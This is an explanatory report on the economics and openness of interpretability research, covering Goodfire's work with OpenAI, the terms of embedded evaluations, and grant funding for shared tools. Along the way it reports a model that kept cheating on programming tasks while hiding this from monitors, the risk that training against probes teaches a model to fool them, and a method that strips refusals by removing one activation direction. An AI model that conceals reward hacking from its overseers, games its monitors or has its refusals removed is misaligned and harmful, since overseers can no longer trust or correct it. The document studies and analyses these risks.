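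Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which fits how the arrangement is described. Evaluators usually write mainly for people outside the company, while contractors write mainly for the people who hired them. Contract work can still make models safer, and Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability, but the public should expect to see only part of what Goodfire learns.

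The two companies had also discussed an acquisition. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

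If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, one laboratory would have held Goodfire's unpublished methods and employed the people who know how to use them, though dictionaries that people had already downloaded would not have been affected. Customers who rent Silico, some of whom might compete with OpenAI, would have depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep selling it. Because Goodfire is independent, people still have some access to its know-how, even if they have to pay for it.

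The arrangement also differs from what Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, expected nine months earlier. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in February, he wrote that leading AI companies were "highly unlikely" to be among Goodfire's main customers. He thought they made terrible customers because each would want exclusive rights. That would require an enormous deal, which would give the company a strong reason to do the work itself. He also saw few ways to make such a deal without revealing Goodfire's intellectual property.

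McGrath did not promise to avoid these customers. He said Goodfire might sell them tools for monitoring a finished model while it runs, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or techniques that passed a high bar for safety. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI, which is closer to the training process than his first example. This still falls far short of training a model against Goodfire's probes, which OpenAI's description of the work does not mention.

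### What the contracts let OpenAI remove

The terms that Apollo Research and Transluce published in some detail show what a contract with OpenAI can restrict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

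| | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | whether models subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | training runs, debugging and alignment |
| Publication | two reports | one final report | findings as the work progresses |
| What OpenAI may remove | confidential information, including evidence | intellectual property and other non-public information | not stated in the description of Goodfire's role |
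| Other limits | statements by employees need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | no published results on internal-only models | not stated in the description of Goodfire's role |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. A similar rule covers what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system missed a week of activity, Apollo can publish this once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain what that leaves uncertain.

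Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Internal models are often more capable than released ones, so the public will get no results on some of the models that matter most. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

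The paragraph about Goodfire contains no comparable terms. OpenAI's announcement has general sections on publication and conflicts of interest, which may cover Goodfire too. Readers of Goodfire's findings would still want to know whether OpenAI is paying for the work, whether it can delay or cut a result, and whether Goodfire may disclose any delay or cut. These questions matter more for Goodfire than for Transluce, because OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire and may do so again. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has invested in Goodfire, which gives OpenAI another reason to be strict about confidential information.

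An earlier review gives one example of what OpenAI asks evaluators to remove. In 2025, METR assessed how OpenAI had tested the dangers of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and OpenAI checked METR's post before publication. METR (2025) reports that its conclusions stayed the same and that OpenAI required one material change, the removal of a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft. METR had included the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to a recommendation for clearer risk thresholds, but OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

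That is one small edit, and METR disclosed it. But the deleted passage concerned how OpenAI had responded to criticism, which is the kind of thing readers of an outside evaluation want to know. Publishing it would not have helped anyone misuse a model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 study from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo's four months of work and Transluce's six weeks are too short to meet that recommendation, and both groups describe their work as pilots. Goodfire has committed to publish "as the collaboration progresses," which could meet the quarterly standard or fall well below it.

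### The hallucination result

Know-how can also stay private when a company publishes a long paper about it. In February 2026, Goodfire reported that it had made Gemma 3 12B 58 percent less likely to hallucinate, or state false things as facts. The result has become one of the company's best advertisements, and an outsider needs several things to reproduce it.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any concept that a probe can read from a model's activations, and its method needs no feature dictionary. It starts with LongFact++, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in areas such as biology, law and history. Gemma answered them, and Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out each factual claim and checked it with web searches.

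Goodfire then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini. The first finds the words that make up a claim, and the second estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that chance is high enough, the system prompts Gemma, in a separate context, to either maintain, retract or correct the claim and to write a response.

Two more probes grade the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. During training, the grade from the relevant probe, $p$, is multiplied by scores for legibility, $g$, and for staying on topic, $t$, which the original Gemma assigns:

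$$r = g \times t \times p$$

If every score runs from 0 to 1, a clear response ($g = 1$) that is mostly on topic ($t = 0.9$) and probably fixes the error ($p = 0.8$) gets a reward of 0.72. An irrelevant response ($t = 0$) gets no reward, whatever its other scores. Reinforcement learning then trains Gemma to get higher rewards. Grading with the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as grading with Gemini, which makes the training practical.

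The 58 percent reduction in false claims comes from the whole system, and the retrained model accounts for a small part of it. Suppose the original Gemma made 100 false claims. The retrained model makes 10 fewer on its own. Inserting corrections while the model is still writing prevents another 35, because the model makes fewer new mistakes once its earlier ones are corrected. The corrections themselves resolve 13 more, which leaves 42. To get this result, the system also writes 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim and uses the probes to pick the best.

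When Prasad and colleagues also ran the system without inserting corrections into the text, the reduction fell to 31 percent. The original Gemma did about as well with the probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. Someone with only the retrained Gemma would therefore get about a 10 percent reduction, while someone with only the probes would get more than half of the full effect.

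| Part of the result | Where it comes from | What an outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Host model | Google's Gemma 3 12B | downloadable weights |
| Questions | LongFact++, from another research group | the published collection |
| Labels for true and false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | a description of how to make new ones |
| Four probes | trained by Goodfire | their design and training procedure |
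| Retrained Gemma | trained by Goodfire | the training procedure |
| Answers before and after training | Goodfire | a public viewer with selected examples |

Prasad and colleagues mention no download of the labels, the probes or the retrained model in their abstract or description of the method. They describe each step, with long appendices on the data and the probes, in enough detail for a skilled team to rebuild the system. The team would have to pay for Gemini 2.5 Pro to check thousands of claims again, and Google hosts that model and can retire it. A newer grader might label some claims differently, so the rebuilt system could score above or below 58 percent for reasons unrelated to the method.

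Goodfire also published a viewer that shows Gemma's answers before and after training, with the detected errors highlighted and researchers' comments on some of them. The viewer is useful for seeing how the corrections read, but readers can't use it to check the rate because Goodfire selected the examples.

Goodfire's researchers have also studied Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the model's intermediate versions and training recipes. Goodfire's Leon Bergen told Ai2 that this spared the team from guessing which part of the training process caused an effect, because they could change one part and compare the result with Ai2's official versions. To do the same with Goodfire's hallucination result, another team would need Goodfire's labels, probes and retrained model.

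### Why outsiders want to test the trained model

The missing parts matter for safety as well as convenience, because many researchers object to training a model on signals from its own internals. They worry that the model will learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behavior. OpenAI researchers saw a related problem in 2025, when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If the same happened with probes, developers would lose one of their few ways to detect bad behavior that a model hides in its output.

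The Cognitive Revolution episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, with Balsam and McGrath, took up the objection that training a model against probes can teach it to fool them. Goodfire's design partly addresses this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text that the model in training has written. The model in training can't fool the probes by rearranging its own activations, because the probes don't run on them. It could still learn to write text that the probes wrongly score as a good correction.

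An outsider could test for this by collecting responses that the probes scored highly, checking them by hand, and comparing the error rates of similarly scored responses from early and late in training. If the late responses were wrong more often, the model would have learned to exploit the probes. The test requires the probes and versions of the model from different stages of training. An outsider who rebuilt the system could find out whether the method tends to cause this problem, but not whether it happened in Goodfire's run.

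In the February discussion on LessWrong, one critic argued that Goodfire would make interpretability harder by selling measurements of misalignment and then training against them. McGrath replied that he would endorse such training in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem. The critic agreed that experiments to measure the size of the effect would be valuable, but did not think Goodfire was the right organization to run them, partly because of how it had treated its employees.

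### Non-disparagement agreements

The critic alleged that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a company, and that some of these agreements were secret, meaning that signers couldn't reveal that they existed. If former staff don't complain, outsiders can't tell whether they have no complaints or have agreed not to voice them.

McGrath called the criticism fair. He thought it would be inappropriate to discuss the details in public, but added that "we no longer have non-disparagements in our default paperwork", which implies that the paperwork once included them. He did not say whether any of the agreements were secret or whether Goodfire had released people who had already signed. He accepted that Goodfire would lose some trust because of his silence and hoped that its later conduct would make up for it.

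Other AI companies have faced the same complaint and gone further in response. In May 2024, after reports that OpenAI had tied departing employees' shares to non-disparagement agreements, the company told most former employees that it would not enforce them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them, and that people who had signed were free to say so and to criticize the company.

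These agreements are relevant to withheld findings because employees are often the only people who know about failed experiments or unpublished results. If Balsam is right that Goodfire has published nearly all of its research, there is little room for a hidden research agenda. But outsiders can't check this from the papers alone, and former employees who are barred from criticizing the company can't be relied on to confirm or deny it.

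### The case for publishing less

Some people who worry about AI safety think interpretability researchers should publish less, regardless of whether their employers would benefit. The question became a public debate in spring 2023. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no general rule would work, and that the decision should depend on how much a finding helps make AI safe compared with how much it helps make AI more powerful. They proposed sharing risky findings first with a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely.

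One concern about publishing interpretability findings was that understanding a model often suggests how to build a better one. An example is H3, a 2022 design for language models that handle long texts efficiently. Its designers tested early versions on small tasks based on induction heads, attention components that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described. From these tests they learned what the earlier designs lacked, and they added it. Around the same time, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, argued that interpretability research should continue but that researchers should stop publishing once their insights could speed up AI development.

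Hobbhahn now runs Apollo Research, and the terms of its pilot with OpenAI resemble the arrangement he and Chan proposed in 2023. In both, a few trusted outsiders see sensitive material and the public gets what remains after a review. Under the 2023 proposal, researchers were to decide what was too risky to share, but in the pilot OpenAI, whose models are under study, asks for the redactions.

Since 2023, interpretability has become more useful for improving products. Alibaba presents its Qwen-Scope dictionaries as tools for developers, and Goodfire's probes make a model more accurate. A finding that improves a model is now worth more to whoever keeps it secret and is also more likely to count as risky under Hobbhahn and Chan's rule, so the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy tend to apply to the same findings.

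Interpretability can also help people misuse a model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing that direction made the models comply, with little effect on their other abilities. Hobbyists soon used the method to publish versions of popular models that rarely refuse. People could already remove refusals from open models with a little further training, so the method only made misuse easier.

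### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire is the only company here that has withheld parts of a dictionary explicitly for safety reasons. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report that Goodfire removed about 30 percent of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5 percent from its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, 3.5 percent is about 2,300.

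Those percentages include "dead" features, which never activate, so removing them loses nothing. Goodfire gives only the combined figure, so the number of harmful features could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of those removed. The large gap between the two models may only mean that the smaller dictionary had many more dead features. Publishing separate counts of dead and harmful features would have resolved this without revealing anything dangerous.

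Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. They came from the training text, a public collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots that included many such descriptions. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath writes that the company also filtered what Ember users typed and what the models answered.

This filtering is closer to content moderation than to protection against serious danger, and Goodfire's own argument supports that view. McGrath and colleagues did not think open dictionaries for the leading open models of 2024 would meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. They planned to keep testing that assumption as models improved.

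The filter does little to stop a determined person. Llama's weights are open and the chat collection is public, so anyone with a suitable GPU can train a new dictionary that includes the missing features, and simpler methods can steer a model toward a known topic without a dictionary. The filter mainly prevents casual misuse, such as turning up a feature for violence in a few lines of code. That was a sensible precaution for Ember, where Goodfire ran the models and would have produced the text itself, but it makes less difference for the downloadable dictionaries.

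Filtering a dictionary makes it less useful to researchers, because it should reconstruct activations worst on texts about the topics whose features are missing. Someone who uses it to study how Llama handles requests about violent crime will see gaps, and may mistake them for gaps in Llama's knowledge. Safety researchers can request the complete dictionaries, but McGrath does not give the criteria for approval, and Goodfire's 2024 posts don't report how many requests it had received or approved.

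### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

People who defend keeping a tool secret for safety reasons sometimes underrate the harm from errors that outsiders would otherwise have found. If Google had kept Gemma Scope private to avoid speeding up AI development, many people might still believe that its features work much better than they do. Developers might then rely on features to detect dangerous behavior when a simple probe would do it better.

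Companies rarely withhold something for only one reason, so it helps to ask what an attacker could do with it. An attacker could do almost nothing with the GPT-4 dictionary, since nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-4 with access to its activations. The labels for Goodfire's Llama features are a clearer case, since everyone who used Ember could see them. Goodfire can't have left them out of the download because they were dangerous.

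A company that withholds something because it is dangerous should also hesitate to sell it. Goodfire's restriction on removing refusals from very large models is consistent with this, because it applies to paying Silico customers too. Keeping its engine for trillion-parameter models private is an ordinary business decision, and Goodfire has not presented it as anything else. It does not look like a safety measure, because customers can use the engine through Silico and similar tools are now public.

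Contracts are harder to judge from outside, because readers don't know what is missing. OpenAI's refusal to let Transluce publish results on internal-only models could keep a dangerous ability from becoming public too early, or it could protect OpenAI from its competitors. Sending the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee helps a little, because its members can see whether a cut had a good reason. But they sit on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so they are not outsiders in the way a university researcher is.

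Apollo's terms offer a better check, because Apollo can say that OpenAI removed something and how much the removal weakens a conclusion. Goodfire could do the same for its own work without revealing secrets. It could state, with each OpenAI finding, whether the company had asked for changes. It could also publish separate counts of harmful and dead features and report how many researchers had received the complete dictionaries.

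## Does commercial money pay for tools that researchers reuse?

Companies that keep some findings private also pay for tools that anyone can use. Google paid for Gemma Scope, and Anthropic's Fellows program produced circuit-tracer. But researchers often use these tools through Neuronpedia, SAELens or TransformerLens, which have relied on grants, many of them small.

### Who pays for the shared tools

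Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia in 2023 before he asked for money. According to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Austin Chen of Manifund then gave him $2,500, although Chen estimated that the programming alone was worth $10,000 to $20,000. Lin later asked for $250,000 to cover a year, including about $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, and $3,000 a month for contractors, with the rest for his living costs. By February 9, 2024, he had used up his earlier grants and was paying the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week.

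The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to AI safety projects, then gave Neuronpedia a year of funding, and Lin worked on it full time. In late 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed a recommended grant of $133,000 for Decode Research. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. The same round included a recommended $639,000 for MATS, the training program whose spare computing time Chanin used for his Matryoshka dictionaries.

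Google paid to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a charitable grant helped pay for the pages where most people see their features. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* describes a plan to make 40 million of these pages, with automatic labels. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and also chooses grants for Manifund, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it.

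Neuronpedia also lists Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and AISTOF as supporters, without giving amounts. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. AISTOF is a pooled fund that has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*.

Other shared tools depend on similar sources. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $18,000 from three people in 2025 to keep TransformerLens going, and $7,000 for SAELens and other Decode projects. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), a copy of an LTFF grant record, lists $90,000 for Bryce Meyer. The largest published amount is Open Philanthropy's grant to David Bau, whose group helped create NNsight (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability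 Research 2024*, 2024). The grant supports his research in general, so only part of it can have paid for software.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Manifund | $2,500 | the first website |
| Decode Research | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 | general support |
| Decode Research | Manifund | $7,000 | SAELens and other projects |
| TransformerLens | Manifund | $18,000 | bridge funding |
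| TransformerLens | LTFF | $90,000 | a year's work by its maintainer |
| David Bau's group | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 | two years of research |

The grants in the table add up to about $1.35 million. The real total is higher, because several funders have not published what they gave.

### What investors have paid Goodfire

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but it still has to earn its investors a return.

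In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* named Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as a participant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by saying that our understanding of AI has to keep pace with its abilities, and he called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for doing so. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, which also included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

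The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, its parent organization. Goodfire's second funding round alone was larger than that total, and its third was 600 times the yearly budget that Lin asked for in 2024.

Goodfire does not say how much of its money it spends on work it releases for free. In February it promised to keep investing in basic research, which it credited with creating the field. But most of that announcement is about a platform for customers, and the company has to show investors that free releases help the business.

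### Why a company gives tools away

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole set out the usual explanation for why skilled programmers write open-source software for free and why companies pay employees to write it. They argued that programmers gain a reputation among their peers and better job offers later, because anyone can see who wrote good open code. Companies gain when the free software increases demand for something else they sell, which Lerner and Tirole compare to giving away razors to sell blades.

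Goodfire's early releases fit the razor-and-blades model well. Its Llama dictionaries were free and could attract customers to Ember, its paid product. Google gains from Gemma Scope in a similar way, because each published study of Gemma gives other researchers more reason to choose that model.

Anthropic, which earns its money from Claude, can also use what outsiders learn with circuit-tracer. For example, it can apply the joint study's lessons about training transcoders to its own models. A free tool also gets future employees used to Anthropic's methods before they apply.

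Goodfire recruits more directly. Goodfire (2025) announced a three-month, full-time fellowship in person in San Francisco for early- and mid-career researchers and engineers. Fellows receive a salary and all the computing they need, and they work with a senior researcher. Exceptional fellows can move into permanent jobs. Each fellow must finish something tangible, which may be a research paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure, so the program doesn't always add to what outsiders can use.

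Lerner and Tirole's account also predicts that people will neglect writing documentation, fixing old errors and making software easy for beginners, because this work earns programmers little reputation. Companies also gain little from maintaining a tool after its launch has attracted attention. Neuronpedia and TransformerLens need this kind of work.

### The cost that nobody wants to carry alone

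Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and when it is hard to make users pay. A downloadable dictionary is close to one. Suppose a full suite takes a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3, roughly what Gemma Scope took, and ten research groups need it. If each group trained its own, together they would use

$$10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

If one group trained the suite and released it, the total would be 0.2 GPT-3 training runs plus hosting, a saving of nearly 1.8 runs.

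The saving doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. Let *C* be the cost of the suite and $b_i$ its value to group *i*. The problem arises when

$$b_i < C < \sum_i b_i$$

for every group. If the suite is worth 0.05 runs to each of the ten groups, it is worth 0.5 runs to all of them together, far more than the 0.2 it costs. But no group would spend 0.2 to gain 0.05, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Without a sponsor, most would do without the suite or train a single layer, which makes the saving of 1.8 runs partly theoretical. The larger benefit is the research that only becomes possible once the suite exists.

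A company will train and release a suite when its own side benefits exceed the cost. If a more popular Gemma is worth 0.25 runs to Google, Google will train the suite and let everyone use it. But Google also decides which models get a suite, and it has an incentive to choose the ones it wants people to adopt, even though researchers might have valued a suite for a rival's model more.

Hosting and maintenance are harder to pay for this way because the costs continue for years. Neuronpedia's license lets companies build products on its code for free, and Lin invited start-ups to do so. That makes the code more widely useful but brings in no money for its upkeep. Decode also accepts public donations, and its donation page shows one donor, David Chanin, the main developer of SAELens.

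### How much do researchers reuse?

Gemma Scope has the strongest record of reuse. At least nine published studies and tools from outside Google's interpretability team use or test one of the two collections. They include *AxBench*, *SAEBench*, Chanin's two papers on absorption and on benchmarks, Jørgensen and Hansen's work on steering, and circuit-tracer. Several studies criticize the dictionaries, which is still a valuable use of them.

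In August 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases and featured nine of them. Seven of the nine came from companies, five from Anthropic or its Fellows program and two from Google DeepMind. The other two were *SAEBench* and the OpenMOSS group's work on attention. Goodfire supplied one of the 35 under its own name, the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary.

Researchers seem to use Goodfire's dictionaries much less than Google's. Goodfire has published six models on Hugging Face, where its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary had 64 downloads in a month and 43 likes, and its 70B dictionary had 55 downloads and 39 likes. The download counts exclude people who downloaded the files earlier and everyone who uses the 70B dictionary through Neuronpedia, so they understate use. Each dictionary covers only one layer, which limits what researchers can do with it.

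Goodfire's work on splitting up a model's weights may prove more reusable, because people can apply it to any open model. Lee Sharkey's team at Goodfire has developed three versions of this approach, called parameter decomposition, and has published a code library for it. The second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

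A small network then estimates, for each input, how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays fully on. A piece with $g_c = 0$ gets a random strength, so the model's output can stay the same only if that piece really doesn't matter for the input. Training looks for a set of pieces that preserves the output while few pieces are important at once.

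There is little evidence that outsiders use the code. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey asks his fellows to choose projects that build on stochastic parameter decomposition or at least draw on its ideas. That brings new researchers to the method, but through its inventor. MATS also gets much of its money from charitable funders, so grants are helping to train people in a company's method.

### What Goodfire did with Ai2's open models

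Goodfire also benefits from other people's open work. In September 2026, Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire had used Ai2's releases to trace unwanted behavior in a model back to the training data, in a study Goodfire published that June. Ai2 publishes the Olmo models and their intermediate versions; Dolci, a set of about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response; and OLMES, a standard set of tests of a model's abilities.

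Developers use pairs like these late in training. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Models can also learn things from the pairs that nobody intended. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these unintended lessons before training.

They first trained an SAE on a version of Llama 3.1 8B and ran both responses in each pair through the model. They grouped features that tend to be active together and, separately, grouped pairs whose responses cover similar subjects. For each pair *i* and each feature group *R*, they calculated

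$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\left(p_{i,g} - q_{i,g}\right)$$

Here $p_{i,g}$ is 1 if feature *g* is active often enough on the preferred response and 0 otherwise, and $q_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected response. They then compared the average inside a group of pairs, *B*, with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \text{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i)$$

Suppose a group has four features for refusing requests. In one pair, one of them is active on the preferred response and three on the rejected one, so $u_i = (1 - 3)/4 = -0.5$. If the average $u_i$ is −0.4 for prompts about crime fiction and −0.1 for other prompts, then Δ is −0.3, and training on the data will probably make the model refuse less often on prompts about crime fiction. Subtracting the average for other prompts matters because preferred responses may be longer, which would make all kinds of features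 look preferred.

The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much DPO changed different feature groups (R² = 0.9). Predictions that grouped the data by prompt instead of response did worse (R² = 0.58). Many of the prompt groups held only about 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which is often too few to change the model noticeably.

The most serious finding was that DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In some pairs, the prompt presented a dangerous request as fiction, the preferred response played along, and the rejected response refused. The method also revealed behaviors that few people would test for. After training, the model praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, gave invented web links on sensitive topics, and readily wrote fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

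Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent such changes. The best for safety was reward shaping, which adjusts the training signal *r* for a response *y* to a prompt *x* by a score *s* for the concept:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

A positive λ discourages the concept and a negative one encourages it. Encouraging refusals of harmful requests worked fairly consistently on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and kept much of DPO's improvement in other abilities. The team also tried to reduce four narrower habits, but only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

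Goodfire released *Predictive Data Debugging* as a detailed paper with an online viewer for exploring Dolci, and the work gave Ai2 a free list of faults in its data. Goodfire is building the techniques into Silico, and its post invites readers to sign up. Bhalla and colleagues do not mention a code release in the main text, so an outside team would have to rewrite the software or pay for Silico.

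Other researchers have already used Goodfire's published method. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests variants of it, among other techniques for finding the training examples behind a behavior. It removes the top-scoring examples from a set of 25,000, retrains an OLMo model and compares the result with that of removing examples at random. The title suggests that filtering works less well than Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reported, where it reduced one harmful behavior in OLMo 2 7B by 63 percent. The two studies used different data and tested different behaviors, so they don't directly contradict each other. The outside test was possible because Ai2 had opened its models and Goodfire had described its method.

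### What would exist without commercial money

The case for commercial funding is strongest for Gemma Scope, because small charitable grants could not have paid for it. At a plausible cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the first collection's 22.5 petabytes of activations would cost about $450,000 a month. That is more than three times the grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Decode.

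If Google had not released its dictionaries, someone else would probably have released a substitute, as the Fudan team's dictionaries for Llama suggest. Researchers would probably have had smaller collections, and more of them would have studied Llama.

It is harder to tell what Goodfire added beyond what others would have done. Its prediction study closely resembles *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, in which Sun, Conmy and Engels also predicted the effects of DPO on Olmo 3 7B from the dataset alone. They used differences in activations between the two responses in each pair, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes in the model's values. *Where do LLM values come from* describes Goodfire's study as concurrent work. Outsiders would therefore probably have had the basic result in 2026 without Goodfire, though perhaps not the tests of ways to fix the problem.

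Parameter decomposition also began before Goodfire funded it. Sharkey's team published the first version at Apollo Research, which he co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round included $251,000 for Apollo. The team later moved to Goodfire, whose commercial funding has since kept the research going and helped it grow.

Other researchers have made the same move. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records a grant of $737,000 over two years for Atticus Geiger's group, partly for open course materials and a mentorship program. By October 2025, Geiger was leading a research direction in Goodfire's fellowship. Curt Tigges, one of three people at Decode who planned the Gemma Scope pages, later led Goodfire's study of neurons. Both still publish, and Goodfire can give them far more computing power than most grants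 would. But they now work for a company, and grant-funded projects have to replace them.

Neuronpedia might have become a company. In a 2023 post, when his first grants were running out, Lin wrote that he was open to investment in return for equity. Investors might have paid for more servers and staff, but they would also have had reasons to charge for access or keep the code closed. LTFF's grant let him keep the site free.

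### When funders change their plans

Grants are not necessarily steadier than company budgets. The LTFF, which paid for Neuronpedia's first full year as a research platform, is closing. Its managers write in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they have other work they consider more valuable and that other funders now support AI safety. They also found that some of their favorite grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. None of these reasons concerns the quality of the projects the fund supported. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

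EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. It plans to focus on new projects and typically give grants below $150,000. Established organizations can apply with new ideas, but maintaining an existing library does not count as one. The LTFF will also direct up to $2.8 million of its remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose projects together. The platform's first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million. Maintainers can apply there, but they will have to make their case to new people.

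Companies change plans at least as quickly. In April 2025, Goodfire said its $50 million would help develop Ember, which it called its flagship platform. It deprecated Ember ten months later, the same month it announced another $150 million. Its newest model on Hugging Face dates from August 2025, so its largest round has not led to more downloadable dictionaries there. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had supplied data and code that helped Lin start Neuronpedia.

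A tool with several funders can survive losing one of them. Neuronpedia has had at least seven funders since 2023, including two AI companies, and it kept running when OpenAI's team disappeared. TransformerLens has had fewer and needed bridge funding in 2025.

Grant money may also depend more on AI companies in the future. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and the LTFF's managers expect billions of dollars from AI companies' employees. Donations from employees would give the companies less control over which tools researchers build than direct company funding would. But much of that wealth is in company shares, so a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce both their research budgets and the grants.
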